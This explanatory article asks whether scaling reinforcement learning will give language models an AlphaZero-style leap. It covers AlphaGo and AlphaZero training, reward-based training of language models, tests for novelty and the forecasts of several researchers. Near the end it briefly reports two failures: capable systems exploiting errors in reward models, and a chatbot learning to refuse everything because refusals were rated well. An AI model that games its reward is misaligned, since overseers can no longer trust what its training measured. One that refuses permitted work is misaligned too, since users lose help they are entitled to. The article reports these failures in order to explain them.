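# Forecasts that scaling reinforcement learning will give language models an AlphaZero-style leap

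## How AlphaZero learned, and how language models are trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The best-known result is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in each within a day. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began by learning to predict text that people had written. Since 2024, their developers have added more and more RL, at first mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

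Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect that, with enough RL, language models will repeat AlphaZero's leap, surpassing human experts in mathematics, science and other work and finding approaches that nobody had thought of. Others think the analogy fails, either because most of the world has no rules that a computer can run and no automatic score, or because language models learn by a weaker method than AlphaZero did. Both sides draw on the history of the Go programs AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which are easy to confuse.

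### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo preceded AlphaZero and started by learning from human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The game involves no chance, and the only score is the win or loss at the end. A computer could in principle work through every continuation, but there are far too many. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Sarah Dean (2026) estimates about 150 moves a game and around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly $10^{360}$ positions.

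DeepMind searched only a small part of the tree and used neural networks to choose which part. Given a board position, a *policy network* gave a probability for each possible move, and a *value network* estimated the chance of winning.

The policy network first learned to imitate people, from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. According to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, it learned to predict the human move 57 percent of the time, against a previous record of 44 percent. Choosing moves on its own, it played poorly, winning 11 percent of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program. DeepMind then had the network play earlier versions of itself and applied a textbook method called REINFORCE, which made every move the network had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After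 more than a million games, it was beating Pachi 85 percent of the time. Language models today learn in a closely related way. Another 30 million games of self-play supplied the data for the value network.

Even so, as Dean points out, pattern recognition of this kind does not produce superhuman play by itself. For that AlphaGo needed tree search, meaning the explicit exploration of many possible continuations before each move. The variety it used, Monte Carlo tree search, had been standard in Go programs since the 2000s. The search runs a large number of simulations from the current position. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at every position $s$ along the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

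$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations through move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy network gave that move before the search, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is over all moves $b$ available in the position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. At first the second term dominates, so the search mostly tries moves that the policy network rated as probable. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the average results. The program then plays the move that the search has visited most.

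In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, four games to one. Move 37 of the second game startled the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would have played it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, lost the game, and later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) calls the move the signal that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

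The story usually includes the claim that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. DeepMind's engineers took that figure from the policy network that had learned to imitate people, so it is AlphaGo's estimate of human behaviour, not a count of what professionals did in that position or a measure of how good the move was. An estimate for such an unlikely move is probably rough. Google gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, the move that won Lee his only game against AlphaGo, so a person can evidently find such a move occasionally.

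The number also shows how much AlphaGo's choice of move 37 depended on search. The network that gave the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human also suggested moves to the search. In the formula above, a move with that prior probability starts with an exploration bonus a thousand times smaller than that of a move rated at 1 in 10. For AlphaGo to end up playing it, the positions that followed must have scored well enough in simulation to outweigh the small bonus. The low prior came from imitating human play, while the simulation scores came partly from a value network that had learned from self-play.

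### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, learned without human games. It knew the rules of Go and started from random play. Over about three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations for every move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, running on one machine with four of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while its opponent used 48.

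To compare self-play with learning from human data, the same team trained a network of identical design to predict human experts' moves. This network improved faster at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within the first 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons.

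A second, larger run lasted about 40 days and 29 million games, and produced a program rated 5,185 on the Elo scale. A 200-point gap on that scale means that the stronger side wins about 75 percent of the time. The network from that run rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without any search, slightly below the earliest AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Search during play therefore added about 2,100 points, raising the program from roughly the level of a strong professional to far beyond any human, although search had also shaped the network during training.

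AlphaZero followed in December 2017 as a general version of the same algorithm. It dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and trained a separate network from scratch for each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
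|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake the reference program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |
| Result over 100 games | no losses to Stockfish | 90 wins, 8 losses to Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses to the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's training took only hours because it used so much hardware. 5,000 TPUs generated the games, and another 64, of a newer type, trained the networks. In chess, that works out to more than 1,300 finished games per second. When playing chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, examined 70 million. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general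 and strong.

### The training loop

AlphaZero has a single network with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training changes. Given a position $s$, the network returns a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, which forecasts the game's result. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations with the selection rule above. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search passes the value back up to every move on the path. A little random noise in the starting probabilities lets the search try moves to which the network gave low probabilities. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. This is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$ because it draws on 800 simulations instead of a single evaluation of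 the current position. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the outcome $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Every position of the game is now a training example with two targets attached, and the program adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

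The first term, the squared error of the forecast, pulls $v$ towards the actual outcome. The second is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so it pulls the network's first guess towards the result of the search. The last term only keeps the weights from growing too large ($c$ here is a different constant from the one in the selection rule). The updated network plays the next games. Its first guesses already contain much of what the last round of search found, so another 800 simulations reach further than before, and their result becomes the next target.

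In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*, May 2026), Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explains how the network can learn when it starts out knowing nothing. Positions near the end of a game are easy to judge, so the network learns to predict the outcome from those first, even from badly played games. The search then uses these judgements to evaluate earlier positions, and the network learns the middle of the game, which is the hard part, last. Jang adds that search isn't guaranteed to improve on the network's own guess, and can lead to a worse move if the value estimates are bad enough. It works in practice in Go because the results of real finished games keep correcting the estimates.

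Two features of AlphaZero's training loop come up often in the debate about language models. First, it had the exact rules of the game, so it could simulate any line of play without error and with almost no compute. Second, it got a training target for every move, including moves in games it lost, because the search could always find something better for that position.

### Training a language model with rewards

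A language model handles text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and becomes a *base model*. Pretraining roughly resembles AlphaGo's first stage, in which it learned to imitate human moves, but uses a much wider range of material.

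Reinforcement learning starts from there. The trainers collect problems whose answers a program can check: a mathematics question with a known result, say, or a programming task with a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, every one a complete run of text from the prompt to the final answer. Chance enters into the choice of each token, so the attempts differ. The checker marks each attempt right or wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An update then shifts the weights so that the tokens of the successful attempts become more probable. In its basic form, for one problem $x$ and $n$ attempts, the update moves the weights in the direction

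$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $T_i$ is the length of the attempt. The model with weights $\theta$ gives that token probability $p_\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline $b$ is a typical reward for comparison, often the average over the $n$ attempts. Methods of this kind are called *policy gradient* methods, and the simplest is REINFORCE, which AlphaGo used in 2016. Versions used in practice also limit how much one update can change the model.

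Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each token in the two correct attempts gets a weight of +0.75, and each token in the other six gets −0.25. Because every token in an attempt gets the same weight, the update also reinforces any false start that the model abandoned on the way to a correct solution. If all eight attempts fail, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

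Jang illustrates the problem with rewarding every move the winner made. Suppose two equal Go players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because it happened on a single better move in one game. That move is then rewarded along with thousands that made no difference. Jang thinks the method can still work, given millions of games and a baseline that cancels most of the noise, but contrasts it with AlphaGo, where the network learns from a search that provides a corrected choice for each position.

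Two models made the comparison with AlphaZero common: OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Both write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and both companies credited reinforcement learning for the skill. DeepSeek also described a sister model, R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests, because its base model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had seen no human games.

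Because these models can try a problem many times, researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try. A model that solves a certain problem 5 percent of the time will usually fail it on a single try, but over 64 independent attempts it will succeed at least once about 96 percent of the time. Comparing a model before and after RL at both small and large $k$ can therefore help show whether training has added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

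In their basic forms, the two procedures compare as follows.

| | AlphaZero | Language model with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights and the rules of the game | Base model pretrained on text |
| One attempt | A full game against itself | A full answer to a set problem |
| Choice of each step | Tree search, 800 simulations per move | Sampling the next token from the model |
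| Source of the score | Rules of the game: win, draw or loss | Checker: right or wrong |
| Target of the update | Search result for every move, plus the final outcome | Higher probability for all tokens of successful attempts |
| Source of new challenges | An opponent that improves in step | A collection of problems |

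## What would count as an AlphaZero-style leap by a language model

In January 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used "Move 37" as a general term for when an AI, through the trial and error of reinforcement learning, finds actions that are new, surprising and "secretly brilliant even to expert humans". He said that only large-scale RL produces such actions, and that imitating experts never will.

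The definition is handy, but it combines several properties that don't always occur together. An action can surprise everyone without being any good, and a good new action can come from something other than RL. Even the original move 37 is a less clear case than its fame suggests. In *What was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who ran the position through KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, reported that the move did not change the probability of winning. That doesn't make it a bad move, because a program's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so in principle even the best move only preserves the estimate. But it does suggest that the move astonished commentators more because it was unlike human play than because of how much it gained.

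Using the term also doesn't commit anyone to a forecast. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy himself argued that reinforcement learning is terrible, though everything else is much worse.

The forecast that language models will repeat AlphaZero's leap claims a good deal more than an occasional Move 37. It is easier to test as six separate claims:

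1. **Level.** The model outperforms the best humans, not just typical professionals.
2. **Novelty.** It does so partly by strategies absent from human data.
3. **Cause.** The gain comes from RL, rather than from more pretraining, more attempts at each problem or a search procedure that programmers built around the model.
4. **Independence.** It keeps improving without new human data.
5. **Breadth.** The gain extends beyond one narrow domain.
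6. **Speed.** The model passes quickly through the human range, from competent to unmatched.

Without level, novelty and cause there is no leap at all. Independence, breadth and speed determine how big a leap it is.

### Level and novelty

AlphaZero and its relatives easily pass the test of level. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If these ratings are taken at face value, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

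Language models have no such ladder. The nearest equivalent is to give the model and the best specialists the same unseen tasks, with equal time and tools, and have graders score the work without knowing who produced it. Open problems are a harder test, because everyone who has tried to solve them has failed. Either test can mislead. Questions leak into training data, the human baseline may consist of the people researchers could hire rather than the best specialists, and some problems stay open mainly because few people have worked on them.

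Systems can also reach a high level in different ways. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Early superhuman chess programs used chess knowledge supplied by programmers and relied on computing power to examine vastly more variations than a person could. A language model that beat mathematicians by trying thousands of known techniques on every problem would also rely mainly on computing power. It would be extremely useful, but it would fail the test of novelty.

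AlphaZero's record on novelty is mixed, because much of what programs learned through self-play was already known to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. According to Beheim, self-taught Go programs converged on openings that people already played.

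Facebook AI (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go as a program called ELF OpenGo and tracked how well it predicted professionals' moves during training. That ability levelled off before a tenth of the training was over, but the program kept getting stronger for the rest of it without becoming any more like a professional. It eventually won 60 percent of its games against an earlier prototype, which had beaten four leading professionals 20–0.

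Novelty is harder to establish in a language model, because the training text is too large for anyone to read and a strategy that looks new may come from an obscure paper. Specialists can search the literature, and researchers can measure how often the base model proposes the same approach. Counting new sequences of words would not help, because almost any long paragraph is a sequence nobody has written before. Go games also become unique quickly. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that 99 percent of professional Go openings had become historically unique by move 21.

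The strategy has to be new as an expert would describe it, and some of the best-known effects of RL on language models don't meet that standard. Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), that models trained on checkable rewards learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth over it. Mathematicians have always worked this way, so although learning it from a right-or-wrong signal is impressive, the strategy is not new.

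### Whether people could learn what the programs found

One way to tell whether AlphaZero has knowledge beyond fast calculation is to test whether people can learn from it, since no one can copy its speed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four leading chess grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

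The researchers searched the network for patterns of activity that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines its search had considered and rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and apply it to fresh positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A concept also had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

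Each grandmaster then tried a set of puzzles built on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The grandmaster who improved most went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

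In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour matters in one continuation, where White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved there. The individual ideas were familiar to strong players, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them combined in a position where players following the usual rules of thumb would choose other moves.

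This result is encouraging, but the study was a proof of concept with four players and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have partly primed the players to look for strange moves. Answers were also counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero, and some players mentioned its move in their notes before choosing another.

Professional Go offers a much larger sample. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of estimated win rate it lost compared with KataGo's choice. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game contained. The earlier that move came, the more novel they considered the game. Quality improved little in the first 66 years,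 but both quality and novelty rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

The regression in their paper supports a more modest claim than its title, which suggests that novelty drove the improvement. Before the programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves gained 0.60 points and novel moves gained 1.11, so the disadvantage of novel moves shrank to about 0.09 points.

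The main dispute is over whether the players understood anything or just memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot fully explain the improvement. They excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the rest still improved. (An essay by Karlsson attributes 40 percent of the *improvement* to moves that players could have memorised, but the figure is a share of all moves.) Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had departed from KataGo's preferred line, and in moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every position on the board is new.

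The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, finds none of this convincing. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* points out that people memorise local sequences in the corners and along the sides rather than whole boards. One of the blogger's practice games became historically new at move 7, yet both players were still following memorised sequences at move 36. On this account, a "new" position at move 30 does not test understanding, and the lack of improvement after move 60, where games are usually decided, suggests that there was little understanding.

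The claim about later moves goes back to *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), which analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. It found gains in moves 1 to 50 and none from 51 to 140. However, it numbered each player's moves separately, so its move 50 falls around move 100 of the game. The 2023 paper numbers both players' moves together and reports gains only up to move 50. The papers differ on where the improvement stops, which matters because memorised openings are unlikely to last for 100 moves.

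The 2021 study is more useful for explaining what caused the change. Play barely improved after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when professionals could see only its moves. It improved markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero began to show them win probabilities and expected continuations. Only players with access to such programs improved.

If the blogger is right about how players learn, we should count local patterns. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted them in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. The pattern that came to dominate after the programs' release rose from almost none to 18.7 percent of the total. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from between 8 and 13 percent to 37 percent. Professionals had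 converged on the same new and better patterns.

The change looks smaller over a longer span. In Beheim's data, which covers 118,348 games since 1600, players' choice of the first two moves shifted briefly around 2018 and then settled down. That shift was much smaller than the burst of new openings in the early 20th century.

Even if professionals learned the corner patterns by rote, the patterns were still novel, because hardly anyone had played them before in a game with thousands of years of accumulated theory. A comparable test for a language model would be whether mathematicians who had studied its proofs later solved more problems of the same kind without it.

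### Cause

Reinforcement learning seems clearly responsible for AlphaZero's leap, because the network learned nothing from human games. But AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search show how much the result also depended on a search algorithm that programmers designed. A rule that excluded any system with a hand-built search would therefore exclude AlphaZero.

A fairer rule is to judge a system by what training contributed. In AlphaZero's case, training produced the evaluations of moves and positions that guided its search. A language model's results might instead improve because a program collects thousands of its attempts and picks the best one. If the model learned nothing in the process, the improvement should be credited to the sampling.

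To show that RL caused a gain, researchers need to compare the same base model before and after RL, with the same tools, number of attempts and length of reasoning. Ideally, they would also compare it with a copy that used the same amount of extra computing power for more pretraining. Successive commercial models usually differ in most of these respects at once, so researchers can infer little about the cause of a jump from one release to the next.

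### An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000

A small calculation shows how novelty and cause come apart. Suppose that a base model takes some brilliant step with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$, the figure that made move 37 famous. The chance that the step turns up at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model finds a step once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 63 percent chance of finding it at least once in 10,000 attempts, and about a 95 percent chance in 30,000. This requires no further training, but it does require a judge that recognises the step and very rarely approves a bad attempt. A judge that wrongly approved one bad attempt in 1,000 would pass about ten bad attempts for every good one. Proof checkers and the rules of Go are reliable enough for this, but a tired human referee with 10,000 drafts to read probably isn't.

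Suppose that the solution needs five such steps in a row and the judge checks only the finished result. The probability of getting all five right is $p^5 = 10^{-20}$, so a success takes about $10^{20}$ attempts on average. At a trillion attempts per second, that would take about three years. If the judge can instead confirm each step before the model goes on to the next, each step takes 10,000 attempts on average and the whole solution about 50,000.

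Training changes these odds. If RL raised the probability of each step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the model would complete all five steps once in 100,000 attempts, even with no feedback along the way. At 1 in 2, it would succeed once in 32 attempts. But RL needs a success to reward first, and a model that succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts would in practice never begin to learn from the final result alone.

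A surprising and correct action is not by itself evidence that training added anything, since the base model might have produced it given enough attempts. Real problems often have several solutions, and a model that has taken one good step may be more likely to find the next, both of which would raise the base model's chance of success. Better evidence would be a solution that the trained model finds in a few tries and the base model misses in as many tries as researchers can practically run. Researchers use pass@k experiments to look for such solutions.

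The other consequence is that how far language models can get beyond human strategies may depend less on how many attempts they make than on whether they get feedback, partway through an attempt, that an unfamiliar path is worth following. AlphaZero was close to the case that takes 50,000 attempts because its value network evaluated every position. In mathematics, a program can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will be useful.

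### Independence, breadth and speed

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero needed no human data beyond the rules. AlphaGo Zero took 21 days to surpass AlphaGo Master, which according to Discover had beaten 60 of the world's top players online. A language model starts from human writing, so a comparable leap would have to come after it has learned from that writing. To test for one, researchers could freeze all human input, including problems and grades, and see whether performance keeps rising with more RL and eventually surpasses the best work in the data. A model could easily pass this test by accident, because new human knowledge can still enter through expert-written marking schemes or through text generated by another model that learned from newer sources.

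AlphaZero's training method was more general than the networks it produced. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero had gone on to learn chess and shogi, but only the method carried over, in the form of AlphaZero. The network trained for Go could not play chess. Language models, by contrast, are already broad because of pretraining, and the open question is whether the *superhuman* part of their ability is broad too. A good test would be to train a model with rewards in mathematics and programming, then check whether it outperforms the best specialists in other fields, such as law or biology. Results on many benchmarks can give a false impression of breadth if every benchmark consists of short problems with checkable answers.

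Improvement has to be fast to count as a leap. Conventional chess programs took decades to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion, whereas AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in four hours. That time somewhat overstates how quickly AlphaZero learned, because its hardware let it play far more games than a person could: 44 million, compared with about 220,000 for someone who played ten games a day for 60 years. For language models, it makes sense to report both the calendar time they take to go from the level of a competent professional to that of the best and the computing power used to get there. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard will show a sudden jump even when the underlying ability is growing steadily.

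### Three versions of the claim

People who forecast a leap, or deny one, are often talking about different things. It helps to separate three versions.

| Version | What RL would have to achieve | New human data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Lift a language model above the best humans in at least one domain where a program can check results, partly by strategies new to experts and out of the base model's practical reach | Allowed | Any |
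| Middle | Do the same in most domains with checkable results, such as mathematics, programming and the parts of science that have good simulators | Not needed for further gains | From competent professional to beyond the best in a few years |
| Strong | Do the same in most intellectual work, including work that no program can check, such as choosing research questions or running a company | Not needed for further gains | As for the middle version, or faster |

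The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, particularly "a few years", but different evidence would count against each version. A model that learned to prove theorems that no mathematician could prove, but stayed mediocre at everything else, would confirm the weak version and refute the strong one.

The AlphaZero method is a precedent for the middle version because it mastered several domains, all with exact rules and an automatic score. It is not a precedent for the strong version, which needs a further reason to think the gains would carry over to work without such a score. The common objection that the world has no simulator applies mainly to the strong version, and someone who raises it can consistently accept the weak one. But anyone who thinks RL only makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do has to reject all three versions.

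## The forecast that more reinforcement learning will take language models past human experts

Many of the people who train language models think the ingredients of an AlphaZero-style leap are already available: a pretrained model and a great deal more reinforcement learning. They disagree about dates and about how much work the method can reach, but they argue along roughly these lines:

1. Pretraining makes a model competent enough to succeed at least occasionally at a very wide range of tasks, which gives RL something to reinforce.
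2. A reward, unlike a human example, does not hold the model to the human level.
3. RL therefore brings a model to expert level, and with enough computing power beyond it, wherever the feedback is good.
4. Developers can build good feedback for more and more kinds of work, and ability will carry over to much of the rest.

Together, these premises imply the strong version of the claim. Without the last one, which is by far the hardest to defend, they imply only the middle version.

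### What pretraining changes

In 2024 Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had both worked at Google DeepMind, were building Reflection AI, a company to make superhuman general agents. Antonoglou had been one of AlphaGo's engineers. Laskin explained the reasoning in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*.

Laskin compared AI systems by breadth and depth. AlphaGo was probably the deepest agent anyone had built, but it couldn't play tic-tac-toe. ChatGPT and its rivals could attempt almost anything, but were unreliable on long tasks because errors accumulate. (A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.) Laskin recalled that RL research had felt stuck before language models. It produced superhuman agents, but each needed so much practice at its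 one task that nobody could see where to get the data for all the others. The internet supplied that data, and Laskin thinks of it as an enormous collection of tasks, in which Wikipedia is practice at describing historical events and Stack Overflow is practice at answering questions about code.

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, why language models should be any closer to general intelligence than AlphaZero, which could also explore and had a very high intellectual ceiling. Douglas gave a similar answer, saying that a two-player game with full information is unusually well suited to RL. On real-world tasks, AlphaZero would never have earned a reward to learn from, so it had no "first rung" to climb from. He said that language models skip the long flat stretch seen in the learning curves of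 RL papers from around 2017, where the system works out the basic mechanics of its world before its performance rises sharply.

Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, made the same argument about reasoning in Latent.Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). He said that long chains of thought would have barely improved GPT-2, just as a pigeon does not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years.

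This part of the argument seems right. In 2024 the coding agents Laskin discussed completed about 13 percent of the tasks in a benchmark of real software problems, and he thought that success rate was high enough for RL to work.

### Whether rewards remove the ceiling

Laskin likens pretraining to AlphaGo's imitation phase, except that pretraining makes the model "pretty good" at everything instead of just Go. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever works. If the reward reflects the truth, Laskin considers success practically guaranteed. His examples are AlphaGo, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft.

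All of these are games, and in May 2025 the evidence from language models was more modest. Douglas said that RL had "finally worked" because there was now proof that an algorithm could reach expert human performance, given the right feedback loop. But he considered the proof conclusive only in competitive programming and mathematics, and he did not claim that models had surpassed experts. As evidence that RL could go further, he cited DeepMind's Go and chess programs, which had used reward alone to learn things no human knew. Patel raised a study in which base models, given enough attempts, solved as many problems as models trained with RL. Douglas answered that the RL in that study had probably used far less computing power than the pretraining, and that nothing in the structure of the algorithm prevents it from teaching a model new knowledge.

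The Go programs used a different algorithm from language models. The update that language models use resembles the one that improved AlphaGo's policy network during self-play, but AlphaGo also needed tree search to become superhuman. Laskin calls the combination of learning and search the most profound idea in AI, and in 2024 he thought language models had only the learning part.

In June 2025 Brown gave a fuller version of the comparison, dividing AlphaGo's rise into large-scale pretraining on human games, heavy computation while choosing a move, and self-play. Language models already had large-scale pretraining, and reasoning models had added something like the heavy computation. They had no counterpart to self-play, and Brown warned against assuming that one would be easy to add. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that does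 not lose on average to any opponent. Mathematics has no opponent, and he expected self-play to produce "really weird behavior" there.

Part of the case for doing more RL is that labs had done so little of it. Patel put the spending on RL at about $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a base model, and asked why nobody had spent more if RL worked so well. Douglas said it made sense to get the algorithm right before committing the money, just as it can make sense to launch a spaceship later with better engines because it may arrive first. He added that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3 as for o1, and that everyone else was scaling up too.

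In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* (2024), Antonoglou recalls that AlphaGo wrongly rated Lee Sedol's move 78 as a mistake and continued to rate its own position as winning. Afterwards the team built a benchmark of such blind spots and tried several ways to remove them. The most effective was to scale up what they were already doing, with a bigger network, more self-play and eventually AlphaZero's better algorithm, until, by his account, the blind spots were gone. He hopes for something similar in language models, which produce amazing results only some of the time. This is a fair precedent for making a model reliable, but every extra game of Go came with a correct score.

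### From good feedback to broad ability

Laskin himself said the fundamental problem for agents is that there is usually no reliable score outside games. Even code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, a second language model that learns to predict whether an answer is good, but a capable system will learn to exploit its errors. If the training examples show a chatbot declining to discuss sensitive topics but never handling one well, the reward model may learn to rate every refusal as good, and the chatbot may then learn to refuse everything. Laskin pointed to an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which found this kind of failure at every model size and with every algorithm tested. An inaccurate reward model also makes search useless, because planning ten moves ahead doesn't help a system that misjudges every position.

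The people who make the forecast give several arguments for extending it from mathematics and code to everything else, and these arguments support rather different conclusions.

Douglas's favourite public example was marking by criteria, for which OpenAI had doctors write medical questions and list what a good answer should mention or recommend. Models scored very well and could also do the marking. His rule of thumb was that a model can probably apply any criteria that an ordinary person could. Taste is harder to teach, and a friend of his who tried to train a model to write well struggled to hire writers whose taste he trusted. Douglas expected AI to contribute to a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel that deserved a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more layers that someone can check.

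Criteria written by doctors reflect what doctors know, so the reward doesn't favour a treatment that none of them has thought of. A model trained on these criteria may still outperform any one of those doctors, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But to the extent that developers extend RL by writing down human standards, they bring back the limit on performance that rewards were supposed to remove, though at a somewhat higher level.

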